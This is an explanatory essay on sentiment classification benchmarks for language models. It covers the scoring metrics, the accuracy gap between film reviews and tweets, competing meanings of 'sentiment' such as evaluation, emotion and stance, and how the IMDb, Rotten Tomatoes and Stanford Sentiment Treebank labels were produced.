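# Sentiment classification benchmarks for language models, and how labels and domain affect reported accuracy

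## The task, the score and a gap between benchmarks

Sentiment classification is the task of sorting texts into a few categories by the attitude or feeling they express. The usual categories are positive and negative, and many versions add neutral. Computer scientists have worked on it since the early 2000s, first with reviews and later also with social media posts. Businesses use it to sort customer feedback, and researchers use it to follow public opinion. It is also now a standard task for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

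Researchers compare models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of texts, each with a gold label, which is the answer the benchmark's makers count as correct. The best-known sentiment benchmarks draw on film reviews, tweets and television dialogue.

*Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample item that calls a film "An ungainly, comedy-deficient, B-movie rush job", and few readers would hesitate to label it negative. An invented tweet is harder to label: "Landed in Leeds forty minutes late, rail strike tomorrow." The news is bad, but the writer expresses no feeling about it, so one reader might answer negative and another neutral. Dialogue is difficult for a different reason. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) reproduces a scene from the sitcom *Friends* in a prompt, where Phoebe says, "Oh my God,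 he's lost it. He's totally lost it." She could be frightened or enjoying herself, and a model that receives only the transcript has to guess which without the voice and visuals that viewers have.

### Scores and baselines

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. A model that matches the label on 471 of 500 reviews has an accuracy of 94.2%.

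An accuracy score should be compared with a baseline, usually the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that ignores the text and always gives the most common label. On a set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, this baseline is 50%. In conversation datasets it can be much higher. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that 47.0% of lines are labelled neutral in MELD, the Multimodal EmotionLines Dataset, which consists of *Friends* dialogue, and 83.2% in DailyDialog, which comes from websites for practising English. A program that answers "neutral" to every line of DailyDialog would therefore be right about 83% of the time without recognising any emotion.

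For this reason many researchers also report F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one class. Precision (P) is the share of the model's answers for that class that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the items in that class that the model labels correctly. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its number of items.

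Weighted and macro F1 can differ widely for the same answers. On DailyDialog, the always-neutral program has a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 1 for neutral, so its F1 is about 0.91 for neutral and zero for each of the six emotions. Its weighted F1 is 0.76 and its macro F1 is 0.13. Working models show a smaller gap. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports a weighted F1 of 0.746 and a macro F1 of 0.396 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on one collection of conversations. A reader comparing figures from two papers has to check which average each paper used.

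Another statistic describes the people behind the labels. Annotators, the people who read or watch items and assign labels to them, often disagree, and some of their agreement is luck. Kappa subtracts the luck. Suppose one annotator calls 50% of texts positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative, and a colleague uses the same labels for 60%, 20% and 20%. If both handed out labels at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40 of the texts. Suppose they in fact agree on 0.70. Then

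kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50.

The two annotators have covered half the distance between chance and perfect agreement. Raw agreement of 70% sounds rather better than that.

A score also depends on how the model is prepared for the task. In a zero-shot test, the model receives instructions and the permitted labels but no solved examples. A few-shot test adds a handful of solved examples to the prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights on the benchmark's training items, often thousands of them, before the test. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared these approaches in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*. He prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he fine-tuned much smaller models of the BERT family, an older design that outputs a label without generating prose. The small models were competitive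 and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. However, both of his sentiment benchmarks consist of film reviews.

### ChatGPT's scores in 2023

In the first version of *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (May 2023), Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested several models, including ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), on 26 datasets. For comparison, they fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, separately on each dataset. The prompts were simple, giving the task name, a definition with the permitted labels, and the required answer format.

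Four of the datasets matter here. IMDb consists of whole film reviews. SST-2 and SST-5 come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. SST-2 has two labels, and SST-5 has five grades from very negative to very positive. The Twitter set comes from SemEval-2017, a research competition, and has a neutral class. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, from the version published in 2024. The last column gives a 95% margin of error for ChatGPT's score, calculated from the 500 items the researchers sampled from each test set.

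| Benchmark | Classes | Majority baseline | ChatGPT, zero-shot | T5, fine-tuned | Margin for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 2 | 46.8 | 94.2 | 93.9 | ±2.0 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 48.6 | 93.6 | 93.2 | ±2.1 |
| Twitter | 3 | 45.4 | 69.4 | 67.7 | ±4.0 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 22.2 | 48.0 | 56.8 | ±4.4 |

(The baselines for IMDb and SST-2 fall below 50% because Zhang and colleagues took the commonest label in the training data, which happened to be the slightly rarer one in their samples.)

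One model, in one study, with nearly the same instructions, thus looks close to perfect on film reviews and mediocre on tweets. The gap between IMDb and Twitter is 24.8 points, which is too large to be explained by luck in drawing the samples. For an accuracy p on n items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 500, that is 2 points for IMDb (p = 0.942) and 4 for Twitter (p = 0.694), which gives a margin of about 4.5 points on the difference. These margins cover only the choice of items, not mistaken gold labels or an unlucky choice of prompt.

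Differences in the majority baseline don't explain the gap either, although adjusting for them lowers some scores more than others. The adjustment uses the formula for kappa, with the majority baseline in place of chance agreement. ChatGPT covered 89% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score on IMDb, 88% on SST-2, 44% on tweets and 33% on SST-5.

T5's results suggest that unfamiliarity with the labels is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's Twitter score. If ChatGPT had only misjudged where the benchmark's makers draw the line between neutral and the other labels, a model trained on those labels should have done better. T5 was trained on 45,615 labelled tweets, twice the number of IMDb reviews it had, and scored 67.7%, level with ChatGPT within the margins of error. T5 is a small model, though, and a stronger one might have learned more from the same tweets. Unfamiliarity looks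 more plausible as an explanation on SST-5, where T5 beat ChatGPT by 8.8 points, more than the margin of about 6 on that difference.

ChatGPT's accuracy also drops on text other than tweets. It is 45.6 points lower on SST-5 than on SST-2, though both benchmarks take their sentences from the same film reviews.

A high score on film reviews does not predict a high score on tweets. Flan-UL2, an open Google model with 20 billion parameters, beat ChatGPT on IMDb with 97.4% and on SST-2 with 96.4%. On tweets it scored 47.4%, two points above the baseline and 22 points below ChatGPT. Someone who chose between the two models by their IMDb scores would have picked the less accurate one for social media posts.

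Zhang and colleagues concluded that two-class sentiment classification is "effectively solved" and that researchers should turn to harder problems. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, still relies on their results for its account of what large models can do. Some researchers also still treat these benchmarks as one task. SentiBench, a test suite introduced in *Targeted Distillation for Sentiment Analysis* (2025), groups IMDb, SST-2 and the SemEval-2017 tweets under one heading, "basic sentiment analysis".

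### The gap in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT's figures date from 2023, and newer models could have closed the gap. The best recent check is *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), which tested 38 models zero-shot on a range of classification datasets, including IMDb and TweetSentimentExtraction, a three-class set of English tweets that differs from the SemEval set. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had a macro F1 of 0.94 on IMDb and 0.62 on the tweets. Mistral-Nemo, a French model with 12 billion parameters, had 0.95 and 0.61.

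The pattern holds across the 38 models. Eighteen scored 0.90 or more on IMDb, and none scored above 0.66 on the tweets. Plain accuracy shows the same drop, so the scoring rule does not explain it. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a relative of Qwen3-8B built to rank search results, classified 95% of the reviews and 65% of the tweets correctly.

Other datasets in the same study help narrow down the cause. IMDb reviews average 293 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while tweets are short. Aarab also tested sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which average 26 tokens and have two labels. Qwen3-8B's average recall across the classes was 0.86 on these sentences, compared with 0.94 on IMDb and 0.66 on tweets. Shorter text may therefore lower recall, but apparently by much less than the whole gap. Financial PhraseBank, a set of short sentences from financial news, has three labels, as the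 tweets do. Mistral-Nemo's average precision and recall there were both 0.79, compared with 0.65 and 0.64 on the tweets. A short text with a neutral option is harder to classify than a long review with two options, and tweets seem to be harder still.

*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop for commercial models. With a basic prompt, a GPT model had an accuracy of 0.91 on SST-2 and 0.62 on SB10k, a three-class set of tweets. A Gemini model had 0.85 and 0.52. The comparison is weaker because SB10k is in German, so both the language and the kind of text change. The Gemini model found 94% of the negative tweets but only 37% of the neutral ones, and only a third of the tweets it labelled negative had that label in the dataset. Most of its errors came from labelling tweets negative when the annotators had not. Adding a few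 solved examples to the prompt raised the GPT model's macro F1 on the tweets from 0.61 to 0.69, still far below the 0.93 it reached on SST-2 with the same method.

*NEPSEE* (October 2026) reports a contrasting result. It tests models on Nepali sentences, using a prompt that repeats the human annotators' instructions. On three classes, the large models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did about as well as fine-tuned ones, the better of which had a macro F1 of 0.877. Models can evidently score high on three-way sentiment even in a language with far less online text than English. The study includes no film-review benchmark, so it does not show whether a gap remains for the models it covers.

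The evidence for dialogue is more limited. *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports a zero-shot macro F1 of 0.576 on MELD and 0.547 on EmoryNLP, both of which use *Friends*. These scores are for emotion labels such as anger and joy. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a separate set of MELD labels for positive, negative and neutral, and a score on one set cannot substitute for a score on the other.

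So the gap between film reviews and tweets remained in early 2026, at least for open models of up to 12 billion parameters. No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to test one of the strongest current models on both IMDb and English tweets, or any single model on all three kinds of text using sentiment labels for all three. It is unclear whether the best models of late 2026 still show the gap.

### Candidate explanations

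A Twitter benchmark differs from IMDb in several ways. It has three categories instead of two, and the Gemini model lost most of its points on the added category, neutral. The gold labels also come from a different source. IMDb's labels come from the star ratings that reviewers gave with their own texts, while strangers labelled the SemEval tweets. Strangers disagree, and if they disagree often, even a perfect reader could not match the gold label every time.

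The meaning of "sentiment" may also differ between benchmarks. A film review is clearly about the film, and the label records whether the writer liked it. A tweet about a delayed flight has no obvious target, so an annotator may be judging the writer's mood, the writer's opinion of the airline, or whether the news is good.

The text and the instructions may also contribute to the gap. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) describes tweets as short, ambiguous and dependent on context. Lines in MELD are also short, averaging eight words. The 2025 paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini often read neutral tweets as strongly positive or negative when the prompt did not define the categories. Prompts matter for dialogue too. In *When to Call an LLM* (2026), a model got 52.5% of MELD's neutral lines wrong when it had to reason step by step,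 against 16.9% when it saw a few solved examples instead.

The last possible explanation for the gap is that models may have been trained on the film reviews, or even their labels, since IMDb and SST-2 have been public for more than a decade. Aarab avoided models whose makers list his datasets as training material, but he could not rule out undocumented overlap. If that overlap is large, part of the gap comes from inflated film-review scores, and the tweet scores may be the fairer measure.

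## What "sentiment" can refer to

Researchers who build and use sentiment benchmarks have never agreed on a definition of sentiment. Li and Hovy (2015), in *Reflections on Sentiment/Opinion Analysis*, complained that "disappointingly little" had appeared on what a sentiment or an opinion is. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of the field, treats "sentiment" as an umbrella term. He traces the name to early work on customer reviews, and researchers kept it when they moved on to emotions and other kinds of text.

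At least five different things now go by the name:

- Evaluation is the writer's judgement that some object, such as a film or a phone, is good or bad.
- Emotion is the feeling that the writer expresses. Its valence is how pleasant or unpleasant that feeling is.
- Stance is the writer's support for or opposition to a named target, whatever emotion the writer expresses.
- The reader's reaction is the feeling that the text causes in somebody who reads it.
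- The character of the event is whether the thing that happened is good or bad for the people it affects, regardless of how anyone comments on it.

Four invented sentences show how these can come apart.

| Text | Evaluation | Emotion | Stance | Reader's reaction | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Senator Hale died last night. I've been crying since breakfast. Nobody did more for this town." | Hale: good | unpleasant | for Hale | varies | bad |
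| "The earthquake killed forty people and cut the valley off from the coast." | none | none | none | mostly unpleasant | bad |
| "The parking charge is clumsy and I resent every penny, but the council should keep it." | charge: bad | unpleasant | for the charge | varies | none |
| "They finally caught Hale fiddling his expenses. Best day of the year!" | Hale: bad | pleasant | against Hale | varies | bad for Hale |

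Most benchmarks allow only one label per text, but the tribute to Hale contains a positive evaluation and a positive stance, while the emotion it expresses and the event it describes are negative.

Evaluation and stance are the easiest to confuse. An evaluation concerns whatever the writer chose to judge, while a stance concerns a target that a researcher picks beforehand and that the text may not mention. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate" among the Republicans. The tweet praises Bush, but a reader can infer that the writer opposes Donald Trump. The stance label also depends on how the researcher words the target. A tweet labelled as in favour of "legalization of abortion" would be labelled as against if the target were the "pro-life movement", although its text and emotion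 are the same.

"Sentiment" can also refer to the feelings of either the writer or someone the text describes. In Mohammad's example "Jamie could not stop gushing about the new Game of Thrones episode", Jamie is enthusiastic, but the writer may not be.

### Writers, readers and events

Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, tested whether ratings change when annotators consider the reader's emotion instead of the writer's. In one of their examples, a journalist may write "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" without feeling anything, while readers in both countries feel a good deal. Paid online workers rated about 10,000 English sentences from news, blogs, fiction, letters and other sources, in one task for the writer's emotion and in another for what an average reader would feel. The reader ratings were further from neutral on average, and individual raters' valence scores correlated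 slightly better with the group's average (0.74, against 0.70 for writer ratings). The instruction evidently changes the ratings, though these averages don't show how many sentences would switch from positive to negative.

Outsiders also have trouble identifying the emotion a writer meant to express. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 American social media users submit 729 of their own posts and label the emotions each post expressed, using a list of 27 emotions plus neutral. Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Kappa between the outsiders' majority label and the writer's own label ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models had a macro F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for people who differed on at least two of these. Unexpressed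 feelings can't explain the mismatch, because the writers labelled what they thought each post expressed. However, choosing among 27 emotions is much harder than choosing between pleasant and unpleasant, so agreement on valence is probably better than these figures suggest.

Whether an event is itself good or bad complicates sentiment labelling mainly in news. In *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) had annotators label 1,592 newspaper quotations, and at first the annotators agreed on fewer than half. Agreement rose to 60% when they labelled only the sentiment towards the person or thing discussed and ignored whether the news was good or bad. It reached 81% after the researchers also ruled out background knowledge and interpretation. Some of that rise may be due to chance, because two thirds of the quotations on which the annotators agreed were labelled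 "objective", which puts chance agreement at about half.

Balahur and colleagues made the distinction because they had noticed that automatic systems gave people negative scores for appearing in bad news, such as reports on the 2008 financial crisis, even when those people were trying to help. However, *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) reports that news writers often convey an attitude toward someone by describing what that person did, without using any openly judgmental words. Annotators who follow a strict rule against interpretation will miss some of these cases.

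### Stance and sentiment

The distinction between stance and sentiment has the most supporting data. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko collected more than 4,000 tweets on five targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Annotators labelled each tweet for stance, for sentiment, and for whether it expressed an opinion about the target or about something else.

The researchers then asked how well a perfect sentiment classifier would predict stance. They converted the human sentiment labels into stance labels, using for each target whichever rule worked best (positive means in favour, or positive means against). Their score was the mean of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against", averaged over the targets. Converted sentiment scored 53.1, compared with 40.1 for always giving the target's most common stance. It scored 61.0 on tweets with an opinion about the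 target itself, but only 30.0 on tweets with an opinion about something else, hardly better than the baseline of 28.6. Mohammad and colleagues had deliberately included harder tweets, so the match may be closer in an ordinary sample, but they also chose the conversion rules after seeing which worked best, which inflates the scores.

Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, examined the same collection and a new one of 6,324 replies on four controversial topics. More than half of the supportive tweets in each collection used negative language. For example, "The biggest terror threat in the World is climate change" counts as support for the target "Climate Change is a Real Concern". In the older collection, 54.8% of the opposing tweets were also negative, according to *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), so negative language was about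 as common among supporters as among opponents. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was only 0.12.

That pooled figure probably understates the link between sentiment and stance. On atheism, about 60% of the tweets used positive language while 63% opposed the target, and many of the opponents were presumably praising God. If positive language goes with opposition on one topic and with support on another, pooling the topics partly cancels the two links. Within a single topic, sentiment can predict stance better than a V of 0.12 implies, if the researcher knows whether positive language goes with support or opposition.

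Classifiers can learn such links and rely on them too heavily. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) reports that two stance models scored higher when most of the sentiment words in a text matched its stance. Adding negative words to a supportive text often caused the models to misclassify it. A model can thus get many stance labels right by using sentiment, but fail on texts where sentiment and stance differ.

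The words that signal support also vary by type of text. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) compares stance scores for scientific papers with the output of four sentiment tools and finds correlations between 0.01 and 0.27. The study counts a phrase such as "we propose a new model" as positive, though a sentiment tool may reasonably label it neutral. Some of the tools came from work on social media, which may have lowered the correlations further.

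### Hard sentences and better questions

Many annotation projects have asked people only whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. Mohammad's *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (2016) lists nine kinds of sentence that annotators are unsure about and label inconsistently when asked that question.

In several cases, the writer's emotion clashes with their attitude toward the subject or with the situation they describe. A politician who tweets about a rival's past misconduct may condemn it but be delighted by the news. People who mock somebody often enjoy it. Prayers and appeals, such as "May god help those displaced by war", use kind words about a terrible situation.

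Plain reports of events raise the question of whether the event itself should decide the label. "The war has created millions of refugees" reports a negative event but gives no sign of the writer's feelings. Reports of victories and defeats are also hard to label, because the same result is good for one side and bad for the other. Whether the writer says that one side won or that the other lost is a poor guide to the writer's opinion. When Finland beat Russia at ice hockey in the 2014 Winter Olympics, most tweets around the world said that Russia had lost. Mohammad attributes this to Russia being the host and a traditionally strong team, not to dislike of it.

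In other cases it is unclear what the opinion is about, or whether there is one. A diner may praise the food and criticise the service. "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed" is positive about the exposure, negative about the lies, and probably negative about Clinton. Someone who quotes or retweets a remark may not agree with it. "Why do we have to quibble every time?" is phrased as a question, but most readers will hear frustration in it.

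Mohammad proposes two questionnaires to replace the simple question. In the shorter one, annotators classify the speaker's language as positive, negative, sarcastic or mocking, partly positive and partly negative, or neither. They should set aside their own opinions and choose the answer that most people would agree with, so "Evolution makes no sense" is negative language even if the annotator agrees with it. This questionnaire is cheap, and annotators need no special education to use it. However, by design, it combines the speaker's emotion and opinion and the character of the event into one answer.

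The longer questionnaire separates them with four questions:

1. What is the speaker's emotional state?
2. What is the main target of the speaker's opinion?
3. What is the speaker's attitude towards that target?
4. Do most people regard the target as positive or negative, or are they divided?

The answer to question 1 is "unknown" for "Mugabe killed millions during his rule", because the text doesn't indicate the speaker's feelings. In "Sorry to see Mugabe kill so many civilians", the target is Mugabe and the attitude is negative. The answer to question 4 is "mixed (opposing sides)" for "Hillary has to answer for Benghazi", since many people view Clinton favourably and many do not.

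The tweet about landing late in Leeds is easier to label on the longer form, because an annotator can mark the speaker's emotional state and attitude as unknown and the delay as bad for most people. On the shorter form, the annotator might hesitate between "negative" and "neither".

The longer questionnaire is more complex. Mohammad warns that annotators, especially online workers, may confuse questions 1, 3 and 4, and that targets can be hard to identify, so he advises training people on a small set first. Neither questionnaire covers the full list of five, because neither asks how the annotator personally reacts to the text or what the stance is on a fixed target. A researcher who wants the stance has to add a question about it, as Mohammad and colleagues did for their stance tweets, where they used the shorter questionnaire for sentiment.

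### Burnham's test of language models

Researchers who prompt a language model for "sentiment" also leave open which quantity they want measured. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) examines which quantity the models return. Burnham compares sentiment to a "double-barreled" survey question, which asks about two things but accepts only one answer. One of his examples of the confusion is a study that used a model trained on star ratings of products to analyse civility on social media.

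Burnham gave the same three prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One prompt described stance and asked for it, one did the same for emotional valence, and one asked for sentiment without defining it. The models classified two sets of tweets. The first had 2,390 tweets about politicians, with gold labels for support, opposition or no opinion. The second was a sample of 2,000 tweets from the SemEval-2017 test set, balanced across positive, negative and neutral labels, which Burnham takes to measure valence.

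He scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient between their labels and the gold labels. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

On the tweets about politicians, the stance prompt matched the gold labels best for all three models, followed by the sentiment prompt and then the valence prompt. The stance prompt's lead was large with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Llama 3 did worse than these two larger models on this set.

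Burnham also compared the labels that each model gave to the same tweets under different prompts. In all three models, the most likely valence label matched the sentiment label. Disagreement was most common on tweets whose sentiment the model had labeled positive. Sentiment and stance labels agreed much less often. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, they differed mostly on tweets the model had labeled neutral, while GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed less often than the other models' on positive tweets. Burnham estimates that a researcher who used a sentiment prompt to measure opinion would get the right label at most about two thirds of the time, before counting other errors.

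On the SemEval tweets, the valence prompt again matched the gold labels slightly better than the sentiment prompt for all three models. Burnham concludes that the models mostly interpret "sentiment" as valence, with some other things mixed in, and that researchers should specify the quantity they want to measure.

The stance result is convincing for the two large models because the difference was big and agrees with what earlier researchers found with human labels. The small gain on the SemEval tweets is weaker evidence. Burnham used one wording per quantity, and another wording of the sentiment prompt might have closed or widened the gap. The stance and valence prompts also included a description, which the sentiment prompt lacked, so some of their advantage may come from fuller instructions. Consistency across the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, since they all labelled the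 same tweets with the same prompts. Both datasets consist of tweets, so they can't show what a model returns for "sentiment" when the text is a film review or a line of dialogue, or whether it takes account of the event or the likely reaction of readers.

### Later evidence on definitions in prompts

No one appears to have directly replicated Burnham's experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Three studies from 2026 are relevant to its logic, although none is mainly about sentiment.

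Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, test the effect of wording, which Burnham's design does not. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, as well as paraphrases that kept a definition's rules and changed only its words. Paraphrasing changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Swapping definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0%, which was 1.8 to 7.0 times as many as paraphrasing changed for the same concept and model. The meaning of a definition therefore affects the labels beyond the effect of its wording. But paraphrasing alone can change a fifth of the labels, which is a good reason not to rely much on a small difference between two single prompts. The study does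 not measure whether the changed labels are more accurate.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found that models can follow the name of a label over the definition they are given. They shuffled the label definitions for three sets of political texts, so that the label "rally", for example, might come with the definition of another kind of protest. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the new definition in 10.75% of cases and the old meaning of the label in 55.80%. Fine-tuning on the original labels strengthened the old meanings. The test is artificial and used mostly small models, but it suggests that asking for "sentiment" and then defining it as support for a politician is riskier than asking for stance outright. The label names may explain some of the success of Burnham's stance prompt.

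Supplying a definition also does little to correct a model whose default notion differs from the researcher's. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to explain toxicity in their own words and compared the answers with the definitions behind six datasets. Within a dataset, models whose explanation was closer to the official definition tended to be more accurate (a partial correlation of 0.41). Adding definitions, solved examples or automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made without them. When the researchers supplied the wrong definition, the labels shifted but the models' stated confidence did not fall. If sentiment behaves like toxicity, a model's stated confidence will not show whether it is using the wrong definition.

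### When one broad label is enough

A defender of the broad notion can reply that the five quantities usually agree, so separating them costs money and changes few labels. People who like a film tend to enjoy it, praise it and recommend it. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) cites work on blogs in which readers' positive emotions were associated with writers' positive emotions. Burnham himself grants that sentiment was a useful measure when programs could only count words, because emotions correlate with many other things researchers want to know.

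Annotators can also apply a broad notion consistently. Using Mohammad's shorter questionnaire on the stance tweets, they agreed on 85.6% of the sentiment labels after the researchers merged its five answers into three. They agreed on about 82% of the stance labels for the same tweets. But a campaign manager may learn little about who supports the candidate from a tweet's tone, even when annotators agree on it.

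The reply works best for texts in which a writer speaks personally about one obvious object and describes little else. Product and film reviews mostly fit. Balahur and colleagues point out that, unlike a news article, a review has a single, clearly defined target. Even in reviews, the quantities sometimes differ. For example, "I sobbed through the last hour. Go and see it" expresses an unpleasant emotion and a favourable judgement. The reply is weaker for political tweets, where predicting stance from perfect sentiment labels scored only 61.0 even when the tweet was about the target. It is weakest for news and for tweets about other people or events.

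Someone who only wants to follow a trend can tolerate more disagreement between emotion and opinion. If the two differ in a steady share of tweets about an airline, a rise in negative tweets may still mean that its reputation is getting worse. The trend becomes unreliable when an event changes one but not the other. A storm that grounds the fleet will produce many frustrated tweets, but the airline may have no more critics than before. Labelling a few hundred tweets from ordinary and bad weeks for both emotion and opinion would show whether the broad label can be used to follow the trend.

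## How film reviews are labelled

Reviewers usually rate a film with stars, a letter grade or a thumb up or down, so researchers can collect thousands of labelled texts without paying anyone to read them. The labels for IMDb and the Rotten Tomatoes sentences come from these ratings. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2 and SST-5, reuses the Rotten Tomatoes sentences but replaces the reviewers' ratings with those of paid annotators, so "positive" does not mean the same thing in every benchmark.

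### IMDb: the reviewer's own stars

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, took reviews from the Internet Movie Database, where users rate films from 1 to 10 stars. They labelled reviews with 4 stars or fewer as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, and left out those with 5 or 6. They collected 25,000 reviews of each kind and split the 50,000 evenly into a training set and a test set.

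Maas and colleagues allowed at most 30 reviews per film and used different films for training and testing. *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the guide that accompanies the data, explains that they did this because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings. If a film is widely hated, a program could learn to associate its hero's name with the negative label, and then classify other reviews of the film correctly without recognising any opinion. Maas and colleagues had noticed this risk in an older benchmark, a set of 2,000 reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee released in 2004. About half of the reviews in each of its test portions matched a training review in both film and label.

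The IMDb dataset has as many positive as negative reviews, but ratings on review sites are usually uneven, which changes how often a predicted label is correct. Suppose a classifier gets 94% of positive reviews and 94% of negative reviews right. On a balanced set, 94% of the reviews it labels negative are negative. If the same classifier is used on a site where 80% of reviews are positive, that share falls to 0.2 × 0.94 / (0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.06), or about 80%.

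An IMDb label records the writer's overall evaluation of the film. It doesn't directly measure the writer's emotion, and the text may not fully support the label. For example, a reviewer can spend three paragraphs praising the acting and music but give the film 4 stars out of 10 because of its ending. The review is then labelled "negative" even though it is mostly praise.

The text of a review can also reveal its label. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, used a program to remove explicit ratings from whole reviews for a study of star ratings. Maas and colleagues describe no such step, so a review in their dataset may still contain a phrase such as "a solid 8/10", which would let a model classify it correctly by reading the number.

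### Rotten Tomatoes: a verdict inherited from the whole review

The website Rotten Tomatoes collects critics' reviews and marks each one "fresh" (positive) or "rotten" (negative). Pang and Lee downloaded 10,662 short extracts from these reviews, most of them one sentence long. Half came from fresh reviews and half from rotten ones. Each extract received the label of the review it came from, whether or not the extract expressed that verdict.

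Pang and Lee wanted to predict how many stars a critic had given, and they suspected that the share of positive sentences in a review would help. To avoid labelling sentences by hand, they trained a simple classifier on the extracts with their inherited labels. They applied it to reviews by four critics, and for all four the share of sentences classified as positive tended to rise with the rating. Not every label had to be right for this purpose, because mistakes on single sentences partly cancel out in the share. In a benchmark, however, a model loses a point each time it disagrees with a wrong label.

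An inherited label can be wrong for several reasons. A critic's grade may not match the critic's text. Pang and Lee quote the critic Dennis Schwartz, who says that his grade reflects an overall impression that his review might miss. The site also has to convert each critic's grade into "fresh" or "rotten", and critics use stars differently. According to the site's explanation at the time, 2.5 stars out of 4 was always negative from Roger Ebert but could be positive or negative from other critics, and 2 stars out of 5 could be positive from Eric Lurio. Finally, the extract may not represent the review. Pang and Lee point out that a review can list many good things about a film before it describes a fatal flaw, so an extract from that list would be praise with a negative label.

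One of the extracts reads, "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." It is labelled positive because the critic gave the film 3 stars out of 5, which the site counted as fresh. Maas and colleagues would have left out a review with the equivalent rating of 6 out of 10.

These labels may help explain why Qwen3-8B did worse on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences than on IMDb in Aarab's tests. The sentences are shorter, but some also have labels that no careful reader would choose. SST-2 takes sentences from the same collection, gives them new labels and leaves out the neutral ones. ChatGPT did about as well on SST-2 as on IMDb, which suggests that shortness alone does little harm. These scores come from different models and studies, so they don't show how much each cause contributes.

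### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank: ratings by strangers

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, wanted to train models that compute the sentiment of a sentence from the sentiment of its parts, so they needed labels on the parts. They also considered the inherited labels unreliable, citing the Communion wafer as their example.

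The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is based on Pang and Lee's 10,662 extracts, minus 57 that were entirely in a foreign language. Some extracts contained more than one sentence, so the researchers used a program called the Stanford Parser to separate them, which gave 11,855 sentences. The parser also divided each sentence into a tree by splitting it into two phrases, splitting each of those into two, and continuing until only single words were left. A sentence of n words, counting punctuation marks as words, produces 2n − 1 phrases, including the full sentence and the single words, so a ten-word sentence produces 19. Many phrases, such as "the", occur in more than one sentence. After removing repeats, the researchers had 215,154 phrases to label.

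Socher and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to a supplement to the paper, each task contained ten phrases drawn at random from the whole collection, so that the surrounding text would not influence the ratings. Below each phrase was a slider with seven named marks: very negative, negative, somewhat negative, neutral, somewhat positive, positive and very positive. There were three unnamed stops between neighbouring marks, for a total of 25 positions. The slider started at neutral, and workers had to click on it even to leave it there. Three workers rated each phrase, so the treebank is based on about 645,000 ratings.

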